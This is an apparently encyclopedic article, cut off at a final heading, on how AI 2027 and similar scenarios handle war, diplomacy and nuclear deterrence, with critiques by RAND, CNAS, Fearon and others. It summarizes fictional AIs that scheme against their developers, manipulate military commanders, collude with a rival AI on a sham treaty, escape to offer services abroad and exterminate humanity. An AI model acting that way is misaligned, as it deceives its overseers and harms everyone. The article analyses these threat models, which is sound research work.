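# Military and diplomatic realism in AI-safety scenarios of artificial general intelligence

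## What do AI-safety scenarios say about war, diplomacy and government?

An AI-safety scenario is a story, with dates, of how advanced artificial intelligence might develop, usually by writers whose chief worry is that humans will lose control of it. Most of these stories involve two thresholds. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks, though writers differ on where the line falls. Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at nearly all such tasks. Since the writers expect both to arrive while the United States and China are rivals, their stories also cover espionage, military threats, treaties and the conduct of presidents and legislatures. Defense analysts and scholars of international relations have objected that the scenarios treat nuclear deterrence, escalation, allies, intelligence services and the workings of government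 in too little depth or inaccurately.

The best known of these stories is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and Scott Alexander published in April 2025 through a nonprofit, the AI Futures Project. It runs from mid-2025 to the 2030s and has two endings, "race" and "slowdown", which diverge at a committee vote in October 2027. Vice President JD Vance read it, according to Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026).

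### How the team wrote AI 2027

None of the short biographies of Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen, Dean and Alexander mentions a career in defense, diplomacy or intelligence. In August 2021, Kokotajlo published an earlier forecast that anticipated, among other things, sweeping controls on AI chip exports and $100 million training runs. OpenAI hired him as a researcher a year later, according to *Introducing AI 2027*. He broke with the company in 2024 and then founded the AI Futures Project to write the sequel. Lifland ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of a forecasting program at RAND, the research organization where several of the critics work. Larsen founded an AI policy group, Dean was finishing computer science degrees at Harvard, and Alexander, a blogger, rewrote the text to make it readable.

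The team's stated goal is predictive accuracy. They began at the present day, asked themselves "what would happen next", wrote that period, and repeated this until they reached an ending. Then they discarded the draft and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players take official roles and respond to a fictional crisis. More than 100 people gave feedback, including dozens of specialists in AI governance and dozens in technical AI work. The team wrote the race ending first, then added the slowdown ending to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises. They recommend neither as a plan.

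AI 2027 calls its forecasting "an impossible task" and compares it to predicting how a third world war would go in 2027, with even less history to draw on. It says the attempt is still worthwhile, for the same reason that the American military games out a war over Taiwan. It also says where its forecasts become less certain. Up to the end of 2026, it mostly extends existing trends in computing power and test scores. After that, AI speeds up AI research, and the report says the real pace could be up to about five times slower or faster than the one it describes. By October 2027, its account of the strategy of systems more capable than people is guesswork, which it likens to predicting the moves of a much better chess player.

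The AI Futures Project has moved its dates later since publishing *AI 2027*. At publication, the team thought 2027 the single most likely year for AGI, but their median dates (the dates by which they thought AGI as likely as not to have arrived) were already somewhat later. Lifland's median for a "superhuman coder", an AI able to do all the coding work of a leading company's best engineer, was 2030. In July 2025 the team moved the median in their forecast a year and a half later, while keeping 2027 as a serious possibility. In their July 2026 story, *AI 2040*, superintelligence would have come in 2030 had governments not stepped in, compared with December 2027 in the race ending of *AI 2027*. The team therefore already partly accepts the objection that 2027 is too early, and the politics of *AI 2027* can be judged separately from its dates.

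### The race ending, event by event

The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. OpenBrain uses AI to speed up AI research, so that each model (Agent-1, Agent-2 and so on) helps build the next. In mid-2026 China's unnamed General Secretary concludes that his country can no longer ignore the race. He begins to nationalize Chinese AI research and gather chips at a secure site beside the Tianwan nuclear power plant. Some Party members discuss a blockade or an invasion of Taiwan, which makes most of the chips American AI companies use.

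AI 2027 describes a fictional American company, OpenBrain, presenting its AI model Agent-2 to the National Security Council and the Defense Department in February 2027. Officials care most about the model's hacking ability. Someone suggests nationalizing the company, but the President's advisers, who are tech industry leaders, talk him out of it. Soon afterward, Chinese intelligence steals the model's weights, the numbers produced by training, which anyone with enough chips can use to run the model. The President authorizes cyberattacks to sabotage DeepCent, a Chinese AI company. They do little immediate damage because DeepCent's engineers have already disconnected much of their computing from outside networks. Both militaries then move forces around Taiwan to signal that they are serious.

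American allies learn almost nothing of this. OpenBrain had agreed to share models with Britain's AI Security Institute before deployment, but it counts only external release as deployment, so the British government does not know about the systems the company uses internally.

The August 2027 chapter has the most strategy. AI now visibly dominates AI research, and defense officials take up questions that were hypothetical a year before, such as whether AI could undermine nuclear deterrence and whether a six-month lead in AI might be enough to leave an opponent "blind and defenseless". The White House draws up a plan to take computing power from lagging American companies under the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the President direct private industry for national defense. It also asks the Pentagon for a plan to attack Chinese datacenters with physical weapons. It gives its partners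 in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance some useful information and limited access to Agent-3. A small group plans for an AI that goes rogue, and diplomats sketch an arms-control treaty. But officials prefer widening the lead to negotiating, and Chinese overtures to American diplomats fail.

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's researchers find signs in September that Agent-4 is working against them, and in October a whistleblower leaks their memo to the *New York Times*. Congress subpoenas administration officials, executives and safety staff. European leaders hold summits to demand a pause, and India, Israel, Russia and China join them. The White House sets up an Oversight Committee of company and government representatives, which has to decide whether to stop using Agent-4 when DeepCent is two months behind. The scenario's summary points out that the people deciding also stand to lose a lot of power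 if they slow down.

In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the committee votes 6–4 to carry on. The General Secretary fears both American power and misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals differ from those its makers intended. He offers unprecedented concessions in exchange for a treaty to pause. OpenBrain's leaders argue to the President that he shouldn't stop while he is winning, and he agrees.

Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's own interests. During 2028 Agent-5 persuades American commanders that China is building terrifying weapons and preparing an AI-assisted nuclear first strike. Chinese AIs make the same argument in Beijing. The American commanders put aside their discomfort at taking humans out of the loop, and both countries waive their usual rules for new robot factories. By 2029 each side has swarms of tiny drones and new missile interceptors. The two governments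 then agree to end the buildup and replace their AIs with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1, which is supposed to want both countries to flourish. The agreement is a sham that the two misaligned AIs have arranged with each other. In mid-2030 Consensus-1 kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

A strategist would find it odd that the great powers in this plot never fight. They arm, threaten each other and eventually sign a peace treaty that leads to their destruction.

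### The slowdown ending

In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the same committee votes 6–4 the other way. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down, switches to a weaker but more transparent model and loses its lead. To regain the lead, the President uses the Defense Production Act to close the AGI projects of five trailing American companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. This raises OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing from 20 to 50 percent.

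In December 2027, Chinese leaders expect to fall permanently behind. They want a mutual slowdown and are considering war if they cannot get one. Diplomats discuss a pause, a joint international project and an inspectorate modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Engineers on both sides have worked on ways to check compliance. Neither government wants to look as if it is giving in, and neither quite trusts the technology, so they reach no agreement.

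By February 2028 American cyberattacks are slowing Chinese progress by 40 percent. OpenBrain's newest model gives the President three options. He can hold back and lose the race, pursue total victory at the risk of war and perhaps nuclear war, or seek a compromise. He chooses total victory ("We win, they lose"). His reasoning, given in a single sentence, is that China may not go to war, and that if it does, the two sides can probably reach a deal before anyone uses nuclear weapons. This reasoning is never tested, because in July the two countries' AIs negotiate a treaty between themselves. China's misaligned AI secretly betrays its own government in return for a share of outer space. Around 2030 the AIs help to overthrow the Communist Party in a bloodless coup, and countries join a world government that is called the United Nations but that the United States controls.

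Kokotajlo's team describes this scenario as muddling through with luck, and admits to optimistic technical assumptions. The political assumptions are at least as optimistic, since a nuclear-armed government loses an arms race and then ceases to exist without firing a shot.

### Other scenarios, before and after

Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher, had covered some of the same ground a year earlier in *Situational Awareness* (2024), a long series of essays that is more argument than story. He too thought AGI plausible by 2027, but he mainly feared losing the race to build it, whereas Kokotajlo and his colleagues fear the race itself. He expected the American government to take over the leading AI effort by 2027 or 2028, and he wanted it to, because he doubted that start-ups could protect or control superintelligence. He made far more definite military claims than *AI 2027*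 does. He thought a lead of a year or so could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's advantage over Iraq in 1991, and might even make it possible to find and disable an enemy's nuclear forces. He also gave allies a larger role, proposing that a coalition of democracies develop AGI together.

Later scenarios include more politics. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control*, which a researcher wrote in early 2026 with help from the AI Futures Project team, keeps the 2027 calendar but assumes three closely matched American companies and a somewhat more competent government. After a faulty AI update kills four hospital patients, Congress goes beyond issuing subpoenas and passes a law requiring companies to submit their models to the Department of Energy for national-security tests. When Agent-4 escapes and offers its services to foreign governments, the United States gives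 close allies limited votes on its Oversight Committee and sets aside 15 percent of the country's AI computing for nations that accept inspections. More than a dozen refuse, including Russia, India, Brazil, Iran and Pakistan. In December, an Iranian drone swarm hits an American company's datacenter in the United Arab Emirates, and Russia and China warn of a nuclear response to further AI progress. The United States retaliates against Iran but does not escalate further. A treaty then shuts down about 90 percent of the world's AI computing for several months.

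This resembles a real international crisis, with third countries, a limited strike and a limited reply. But an AI still gives the decisive advice, persuading American leaders to take the threats seriously, and AIs again draft the settlement.

Other writers have accepted the team's invitation to produce rival stories. In *An “Optimistic” 2027 Timeline*, the destruction of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips, sets both countries back by years because replacement factories are more than four years away even in hopeful projections. War delays AGI in that story, whereas the threat of war speeds it up in *AI 2027*. *AI 2040* recommends that the American and Chinese governments act together to put off superintelligence until 2040. In a complaint similar to those made about *AI 2027*, the blogger Dave Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political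 Feasibility* that the plan treats Taiwan and other third parties as side issues when they are part of the problem.

### Second strike, escalation and preventive attack

Three ideas from strategic studies recur in the dispute.

Second-strike capability is the ability to answer a nuclear attack with a devastating nuclear attack. Governments protect it by hiding weapons, above all on submarines, and by keeping others on the move. While both sides have it, neither can expect to gain by striking first, and nuclear deterrence depends on this. To avoid retaliation, an attacker would need a disarming first strike, which destroys or disables all of the opponent's nuclear weapons before the opponent can use them. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence might make this possible, but many of the critics doubt it.

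A conflict escalates when it becomes more violent or riskier. Strategists picture escalation as a ladder, with sanctions and cyberattacks near the bottom and all-out nuclear war at the top. Leaders can stop on any rung or climb back down, and much of crisis diplomacy involves giving the other side a reason to do so. Leaders can also escalate by accident, when one side mistakes a limited move for the start of something larger.

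A government launches a preventive attack because it expects its opponent to be stronger later, and a preemptive attack because it believes its opponent is about to attack. Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor is a standard example of a preventive attack. In *AI 2027*, the Pentagon's plan to attack Chinese datacenters is preventive, and so is the war that Chinese leaders consider in the slowdown ending.

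### The critics

The people who find the scenarios unrealistic do not form a single school of thought, and some of them share many of the scenario writers' fears. One is Jim Mitre, who directs RAND's work on global and emerging risks. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, his testimony to a Senate subcommittee about a week before *AI 2027* appeared, Mitre (2025) asked what the government would do if a company announced a model equal to a million programmers, each as good as the top 1 percent of humans. Agent-3, a fictional model in *AI 2027*, is in that range because its copies do the work of 50,000 of the best human coders at thirty times human speed.

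The testimony draws on a paper that Mitre wrote with his RAND colleague Joel Predd. They set out five problems that AGI could pose:

- Wonder weapons: a country that gets AGI first might gain a sudden, decisive military advantage, for instance a cyberattack that leaves the victim unable to reply.
- Systemic shifts in power: AGI might change the balance between countries more gradually, through their economies, armed forces and societies.
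- Nonexperts with weapons of mass destruction: AI might teach people without training to build them.
- Artificial entities with agency: AI systems might act on their own in ways that threaten global security.
- Instability: the pursuit of AGI might itself cause dangerous rivalry and miscalculation, whether or not anyone succeeds.

The Washington Times (2025) picked out the first of these, quoting Mitre on the "sudden emergence of a decisive wonder weapon". NSI's *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025) summarizes a talk in which Mitre also stressed that progress on one problem can make another worse. For example, a government that rushes to get a wonder weapon first adds to the instability. *AI 2027* touches all five problems and joins them into one chain of events, while RAND treats them as separate possibilities that policy has to balance.

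RAND and Perry World House, a global-affairs institute at the University of Pennsylvania, commissioned a set of papers on the race to AGI. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) includes work by James Fearon, a political scientist known for his work on why states fight wars they would do better to avoid, and Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI. According to Perry World House, the contributors disagree about whether the greater danger lies in the ambiguous period before AGI or in a fast, competitive race to reach it. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on RAND's "Day After AGI" games, in which participants work through an AI crisis with a simulated National Security Advisor. Jon Lindsay, a scholar of technology and war who also wrote for Perry World House, takes a harsher tone in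 *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (2025). He writes that excitement about AGI is "white hot", "and that makes me suspicious".

*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, sets out to "inject some realism into a debate that often veers into the fantastical". The criticism is aimed at the debate as a whole, and two of the paper's own proposals would fit in the scenario *AI 2027*. It recommends that American officials hold an exercise on when and how to stop China from developing AGI, and that they prepare to steal the technology if China gets it first. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, another Washington think tank, and Nikita Lalwani have argued that AI is unlikely to undo nuclear deterrence.

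### Four charges

These critics make four different charges, and an answer to one of them may leave the others untouched.

*AI 2027* covers deterrence, allies, spies, legislatures and bureaucracy, but thinly. The most common criticism of AI-safety scenarios, that they leave these subjects out, is therefore mostly false of *AI 2027* if taken literally. It even mentions the slowness of Pentagon procurement. But officials ask whether AI undermines nuclear deterrence, and nobody in the story answers. The main narrative mentions submarines, which usually carry a second-strike force, only once, as a place where a few sailors briefly outlive the final plague. The plan to strike Chinese datacenters comes up again in October 2027 only as an option that seems extreme, and no official discusses how China would respond. The story includes subpoenas, but they lead to no hearing that changes anything.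 The scenario is much more detailed about AI itself, giving the number of copies of each model, their speed, and a seven-stage account of how training distorts an AI's goals.

Critics also argue that these scenarios misunderstand how states work. In *AI 2027*, American and Chinese leaders accept that a small gap in AI today means a critical gap in military power tomorrow. CNAS disputes that the first leads so directly to the second. A state with AGI would still have to turn it into wealth, weapons and influence at a lower cost than the alternatives, and sometimes this could prove unworkable. If so, the state that is behind has less reason to panic, and the state that is ahead has less reason to race. This objection only partly undermines the scenario, because its leaders race on a belief about AI that real leaders might share even if CNAS is right that it is false.

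Critics also object that events happen too quickly. Superintelligence arrives ten months after the theft of Agent-2. In the slowdown ending, a summit fails in June 2028, the treaty follows in July, and by August both sides are replacing their chips. The first Soviet-American agreements to limit strategic arms took about two and a half years to negotiate. The team replies that superintelligent AIs would do the negotiating, but this helps only if AI progress is as fast as they suppose. By their own estimate, it could be five times slower. The events of 2027 would then take about five years, long enough for court cases, a change of president and a good deal of ordinary diplomacy. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control* accepts the point in principle. Its author thinks the story would run much the same in 2030 or 2035, but that it depends on how quickly AI improves once the process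 starts.

The last criticism is that the scenarios treat each state as a single actor with one set of beliefs and one plan. This is only partly true of *AI 2027*, which has hawks and doves in Beijing, an opposition party in Congress and a committee that splits 6–4. But the factions in Beijing mostly talk until the General Secretary decides, and his decision then takes effect across the country. CNAS published an analysis of actual Chinese policy in August 2026, just after the point in the story when the General Secretary commits fully to the race. It considered four interpretations of China's approach to AGI and concluded that the truth was a "messy and still-developing mix" of all of them. It found that AGI was becoming a higher priority for Beijing but did not guide the Chinese AI community as it did Silicon Valley, and perhaps never would.

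## Could the country with the best AI escape nuclear retaliation?

The defense officials in *AI 2027* leave open whether AI could undermine nuclear deterrence. Five months after the scenario appeared, James Fearon argued in his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues that it could not. Fearon uses "AGI" for anything from today's models to superintelligence, because people have claimed revolutionary military effects for all of them and he wants his argument to cover the whole range.

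If he is right, much of the fear that drives the scenarios is misplaced. A country that can't escape retaliation can't safely conquer a nuclear rival, however good its AI is, so the rival can survive losing the AI race.

### Fearon's argument

Fearon begins with the economist and nuclear strategist Thomas Schelling's 1966 point that nuclear weapons were revolutionary because they let a country destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army, not because they were so destructive. A country that is losing on the battlefield keeps this power as long as some of its nuclear weapons survive.

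Fearon's main example is North Korea. It has less than half of South Korea's population, 7 percent of America's and 2 percent of China's, and its economy is tiny compared with any of theirs. Before 1945 such a country would have been almost helpless against a determined great power unless another great power protected it. Fearon argues that its nuclear forces now make it quite secure against invasion. The United States has thousands more warheads and still hasn't been able to make the Kim family give up its weapons program. AI might make a country far richer and give it better drones and tanks, but the United States already has those advantages over North Korea and can't use them to take Pyongyang.

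North Korea shows that wealth and firepower aren't enough to make a nuclear state obey, but it is weaker evidence that the nuclear weapons are the reason. Fearon concedes in a note that Seoul is within range of a conventional missile barrage, so North Korea could do terrible damage without nuclear weapons. Nobody invaded North Korea in the 53 years between the Korean armistice and its first nuclear test.

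Fearon also compares conventional conflict to a wrestling match, which the bigger and more skillful side tends to win, and nuclear conflict to an auction. Nuclear states bid for something they both want by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, or even by using one or two nuclear weapons, and the side that is losing the conventional battle can keep bidding. Which side cares more therefore matters at least as much as which side is stronger. Kim Jong Un plausibly cares more about staying in power than any foreign government cares about removing him. War remains possible, and becomes more likely the more both sides care, as with Berlin, Cuba, Kashmir or Taiwan.

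To escape nuclear retaliation, a country would need AI to give it either a disarming first strike or a defense that stops nearly everything the victim fires back. Fearon thinks both are unlikely. He makes one exception for an AI that could control the minds of chosen people, if one side got it first.

### Who thinks AI could do it

The best-known statement of the opposite view is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, an AI-safety researcher, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. The paper warns that AI could give one state a "strategic monopoly", meaning complete dominance even over nuclear-armed rivals. It lists several inventions that might bring this about, including a "transparent ocean" that would reveal where submarines are, AI that could pinpoint every mobile missile launcher, and an AI-enabled missile defense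 that would remove the enemy's ability to strike back.

Each of these gets about a sentence, with no explanation of how it would work. The more general argument behind them is that superintelligence would speed up all military invention at once, so its sole owner might overwhelm other countries as the Conquistadors overwhelmed the Aztecs. Aschenbrenner similarly compares a short lead in AI to the coalition's advantage over Iraq in 1991.

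Iraq had no nuclear weapons in 1991, which weakens the comparison. That war also led to an earlier version of the same prediction. Herbert Lin (2025), in his review of the book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*, quotes the head of the US Air Force, who said in 1996 that it would become possible in the first quarter of the new century to find and target anything that moved on the earth's surface. That period has ended, and as far as anyone outside government knows, no country can find all of its rivals' submarines and mobile launchers.

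Govind Pimpale, an AI policy researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, made a more detailed case in June 2026. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that a disarming strike has always been physically possible but too expensive. Pimpale thinks that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware by a factor of ten. A country with a large AI lead could then afford the satellites, underwater drones and interceptors needed for such a strike, while its rivals couldn't afford to respond.

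### Finding the submarines

Seawater blocks radar and almost all other electromagnetic radiation, so navies mostly have to listen for submarines, and only low-frequency sound travels far. The ocean distorts that sound, shipping adds background noise, and designers work hard to make submarines quiet. Nuclear submarines sometimes collide because they can't detect each other. Winter-Levy explained this in a March 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that publishes career advice and a podcast. He and Lalwani, who used to work on technology and national security at the White House, went through the parts of a nuclear arsenal one at a time and asked what AI could do to each.

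They think AI could most plausibly help find submarines by combining many weak signals. These might include sonar, the slight disturbance that a steel hull makes in the local magnetic field, and the faint surface wake that satellite radar can sometimes detect. Pimpale would add satellites that scan the sea with pulses of light, which he says could reveal even a stationary submarine down to about 200 meters in clear weather. He accepts that satellites would give only glimpses, so underwater drones would have to track the submarines. Today's drones can't operate well enough on their own to do this, but he expects AI to fix that.

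Winter-Levy is doubtful about the drones. Most have little endurance and can communicate secretly only over short distances, and making even part of the ocean transparent would take an enormous number of them. Some would have to work in waters the enemy patrols, where the enemy could sabotage them. A navy can also jam sensors, or play recordings of its own submarines underwater as decoys. Russia and China generally keep their submarines near home, where they can protect them. Fearon passes on a colleague's suggestion that, if the oceans did become transparent, the great powers could put their missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai.

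The critics rely heavily on the threatened country adapting in time, which Cold War history gives some reason to doubt. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow stretches of water, such as the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, to reach the open ocean. The Americans never came close to being able to find every submarine at once, but the Soviet Union was slow to adapt, even though it was a superpower with every reason to hurry.

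### Finding the mobile launchers

Russia and China also carry nuclear missiles on large trucks, which they hide in tunnels and under bridges and move when satellites are least likely to see them. The United States, Britain and France have no such trucks.

AI is better suited to finding missile trucks on land than submarines at sea. The United States probably already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine, and China parades its launchers through Beijing, where anyone can photograph them and train a recognition program on the pictures. An attacker also doesn't need to know exactly where a truck is. In most published models, the attacker drops nuclear warheads across the whole area where the truck might be, so anything that shrinks the area means fewer warheads are needed.

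If a satellite sees a truck and then loses it, the truck could be anywhere in a circle whose radius is its speed multiplied by the time since the sighting (ignoring its need for roads). The circle's area grows with the square of each. Cutting the time from an hour to ten minutes makes the area 36 times smaller, which is why more satellites and faster analysis matter so much. But doubling the truck's speed makes the area four times larger, and Winter-Levy mentions faster driving as one of several countermeasures that need no advanced technology. Lalwani adds nets over roads, fake launchers and, in a war, attacks on the satellites themselves, and a country with poor AI can use most of these countermeasures.

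### Would more data solve the problem?

Edward Geist, the RAND researcher whose book Lin reviewed, goes further than Fearon. He thinks no computer, however powerful, can be counted on to lift the fog of war. According to Lin, Geist has two reasons.

Sensors break and enemies lie, so an analyst needs a theory of which data to ignore. More data can't supply that theory, because the new data may be unreliable too.

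Geist's other reason comes from computational complexity, the branch of computer science that studies how much work a problem takes as it gets bigger. In sensor fusion, which combines reports from many sensors into one picture, each new report rules out some false pictures but also has to be compared with all the others. The work can grow faster than anyone can add computers. Suppose three kinds of sensor each report 20 objects, and the analyst has to decide which reports refer to the same object. There are about 6 × 10³⁶ ways to match them, and a fourth kind of sensor would multiply that number by 2.4 × 10¹⁸. Fast methods can find the best match for two kinds of sensor without trying every combination, but nobody knows a fast method that always works for three or more, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

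Lin admires the book but points out two limits to this result. First, it holds only for the worst cases, and most situations a commander actually faces might be much easier. Second, exact answers may be unnecessary. Programs can often find a nearly optimal answer with far less computing if their designers understand the problem well enough to simplify it.

Both limits matter less here than they would in civilian life. A government that hides missiles will use decoys to make the search as hard as it can, while weather forecasters face no such opponent. Nearly optimal routes are good enough for a delivery company, but a nearly complete first strike leaves someone alive to retaliate. Still, Geist's argument covers only inferring positions from ambiguous data. It doesn't rule out a new sensor that gives clear data, a spy with the patrol schedule, or an attack on the network that carries the order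 to fire. Winter-Levy, who shares Geist's conclusion about deterrence, says he may not go as far as calling the problem intractable.

Geist also expects AI to help the hider more than the seeker. Hendrycks and his colleagues list a "fog of war machine", which uses AI to mask a country's intentions and capabilities, among the inventions that could weaken deterrence. Geist's book discusses the same idea. However, a country could also use such a machine to protect its missiles.

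### One hundred and ten targets

An attacker that is very likely to destroy any single nuclear weapon could still fail to destroy them all. Suppose a country has 110 weapons that could survive a first strike, say 100 mobile launchers and 10 submarines at sea, and the attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each. If the attempts are independent, the chance of destroying all of them is 0.99 multiplied by itself 110 times, or about 33 percent. At 99.9 percent for each target, it rises to about 90 percent. To be 99 percent sure of destroying them all, the attacker could have no more than about a 1 in 11,000 chance of missing each target.

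The 33 percent chance of complete success assumes that attacks on different targets fail independently, which is a strong assumption. If the attacker instead relies on a single tracking system that works perfectly 99 percent of the time and otherwise fails completely, each target still has a 99 percent chance of destruction, but the chance of destroying the whole arsenal also rises to 99 percent. In the remaining 1 percent of cases, all 110 weapons survive. Fearon doubts that anyone could estimate the odds of an operation that depends on thousands of uncertain steps, and he is probably right. But having many steps makes success improbable only if the steps can fail separately.

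Correlation can also hurt the attacker. Suppose planners calculate a 99.9 percent chance of destroying each target, which gives them a 90 percent chance of destroying all 110. But there is a one-in-five chance that the enemy has good decoys they haven't noticed. If it does, the chance for each target is really 90 percent, and the chance of destroying all 110 is about one in 100,000. The overall chance of success therefore falls to about 72 percent, and better missiles couldn't raise it above 80 percent. To do better, the planners would have to find out about the decoys. They can't do that by rehearsing against the real arsenal, because a full rehearsal would look like the start of a war.

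### Disabling the command network

The most tempting way to make the defender's weapons fail together is to attack the system that sends launch orders. Suppose a cyberattack has a 50 percent chance of blocking every launch order until the attacker has destroyed all the weapons. If it fails, the attacker still has the original 33 percent chance of success. The overall chance of success is then about 67 percent, double what it was. If the cyberattack has a 90 percent chance of working, the overall chance is 93 percent. Winter-Levy considers cyberattacks the most plausible way for AI to affect nuclear command, and the hardest part of the problem to assess.

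The American command system has more than 150 smaller systems, including warning satellites, radars, command centers and radio links. Some countries have bunkers about 700 meters underground, which could survive a direct hit from a large nuclear weapon. A hacker would probably need lasting, hidden access to several networks that run different software, and would risk discovery the whole time. A government that discovered the intrusion might take it for the start of a nuclear attack.

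Fearon recommends separating these systems far more strictly from outside networks. For orders that must still travel by radio, he suggests combining strong encryption with printed tables of random codes that only the sender and receiver hold. In 2026, after he wrote, AI found new weaknesses in some encryption schemes, but a truly random code that is used only once contains no pattern for an AI to find. He also notes that an attack on communications works only until the victim repairs the network, so to prevent retaliation the attacker would have to destroy the missiles or topple the government before then.

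Some countries have arranged to retaliate even if their command system is destroyed. A British submarine carries a sealed letter from the prime minister, which may order retaliation. The commander opens it after concluding that a nuclear attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to retaliate automatically if its leadership died. Because of such arrangements, an attacker that disables the command system still has to destroy the weapons separately, which in Britain's case means finding the submarine.

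### Stopping the missiles that remain

Missile defense has the worst reputation of the three routes. A land-based missile takes less than 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia or China. In that time the defender has to detect the launch, track perhaps hundreds of objects moving at 20 times the speed of sound, tell warheads from decoys and hit the right ones. Lalwani thinks the American system would probably stop a single missile but would do far worse against a barrage. Winter-Levy cites a cost of around $3.5 trillion over 20 years for a system that might block North Korea's long-range missiles but certainly not Russia's. AI could help recognize decoys, but it would have to learn by observing the enemy's tests, which the enemy can falsify.

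Fearon considers the strike and the defense separately, but an attacker would use both. *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, a longer version of Pimpale's argument, treats missile defense as the key to the plan because even a good strike will miss some weapons.

The arithmetic partly supports him. In the same example, the attacker has an independent 99 percent chance of destroying each of 100 launchers and 10 submarines. If each launcher carries one missile and the attacker's defense can reliably stop three, the attacker can miss up to three launchers and still escape unharmed, provided it destroys every submarine. Its chance of escaping unharmed rises from 33 percent to about 89 percent. Most of the remaining danger comes from the submarines. According to Winter-Levy, each could carry as many as 200 warheads, so a modest missile defense would do very little against one that survived.

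Pimpale expects AI to make a much larger defense affordable, but his figures don't fully support this. He uses the cost-exchange ratio, which compares the price of one more weapon with the price of neutralizing it. In his example, a missile costs $1 million, and AI reduces the price of an interceptor from $10 million to $100,000. That is a hundredfold reduction, but he forecasts only a tenfold one, which would make the two prices equal. Even a tenfold reduction looks optimistic. At Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, two rocket companies he gives figures for, research, development and administration make up between about half and two-thirds of spending. If AI did all that work for free, costs would fall to between about a third and a half of their current level, and the rest of the saving would have to come from production. Pimpale does argue that components are expensive largely because of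 the engineering and testing that go into them. A country that had become far richer than its rival might also build interceptors even if they cost more than the missiles they stop.

Even a perfect missile defense would leave other ways to deliver a nuclear bomb. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can travel thousands of miles, apparently in part because of American missile defense. Fearon suggests that a desperate government could smuggle small nuclear weapons into its rival's cities along drug-trafficking routes. Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia in 2025 to attack airfields, so the idea isn't far-fetched. But it would be an alarming way to restore stability, because people in every city would have to wonder whether a bomb was already hidden there.

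### How much time would the other side have?

All of these countermeasures take time, and the critics are least sure how much time there would be. Winter-Levy and Lalwani say the result depends on how quickly AI progress turns into military advantage and how quickly the threatened country adapts. If AI goes from below human ability to far above it within months, there could be a dangerous period before anyone responds. Lalwani says this could change the calculation about deterrence, and that governments should prepare for it even if they think it unlikely.

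If an attacker had to fill the sea with sensors or put tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit, its rivals would see the build-up and have time to respond. Better software for analyzing the data a country already collects would be almost invisible, and Winter-Levy names this as the case in which a rival might not know that its forces had become vulnerable. But such software would rely on existing sensors, which weren't built to track every submarine at once. A first-strike capability gained suddenly would therefore be less complete than one that required years of visible construction, unless AI can also speed up construction. *AI 2027* assumes that it can, with special economic zones producing a million robots a month by the end of 2028.

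A government that could strike wouldn't necessarily do so. The United States had nuclear weapons for several years before the Soviet Union did and didn't attack. Nuclear strategists have also long disagreed about how good the odds would need to be. Most academics hold that destroying 90 percent of Russia's or China's weapons would be pointless, since the remaining 10 percent would devastate the United States. American policy has long favored "damage limitation", the view that losing two cities is very different from losing 20 and that the ability to reduce the number is worth having. On this view, the imperfect strike in the arithmetic above has some value, if only because it makes American threats more believable.

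Pimpale thinks that AI would also weaken the moral objection to a disarming strike. More accurate missiles could use much smaller warheads, with little or no fallout. He estimates that a strike might then kill tens of thousands of people, whereas a Cold War strike would have killed millions. He doesn't explain how leaders would come to trust this estimate when nobody had ever tried such a strike.

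### More dangerous crises

Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect deterrence to survive, but they don't find this especially reassuring. The measures that protect a nuclear arsenal help deterrence by making retaliation more certain, but they can also make accidents more likely and make it easier for someone to start a nuclear war by mistake. A launcher that drives faster is more likely to crash. A government that fears eavesdropping may talk to its forces less often, and one that fears for its command network may let lower-ranking officers decide when to fire.

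Fearon accepts this drawback. He proposes, among other things, missiles that crews program before launch and that need no further contact with headquarters, which protects them from hackers but also means that nobody can redirect them. He thinks a deliberate surprise attack is unlikely, and worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to strike. Geist likewise argues in *Deterrence under uncertainty* that AI could greatly affect stability without making any retaliatory force vulnerable. Pimpale disagrees with all of them about whether deterrence could fail, but he also expects that, before anyone has finished building the systems he describes, governments will build more weapons and rely more on launching at the first warning of attack.

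On the narrower question, the critics have the stronger argument for the next several years. Nobody has described a disarming strike in enough detail to show that it would work against a country trying to prevent it, and the most detailed attempt depends on larger cost savings than its own figures show. The critics' case is weaker against superintelligence that arrives suddenly and can build things quickly, which is the scenario *AI 2027* describes.

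### Does AI 2027 need deterrence to fail?

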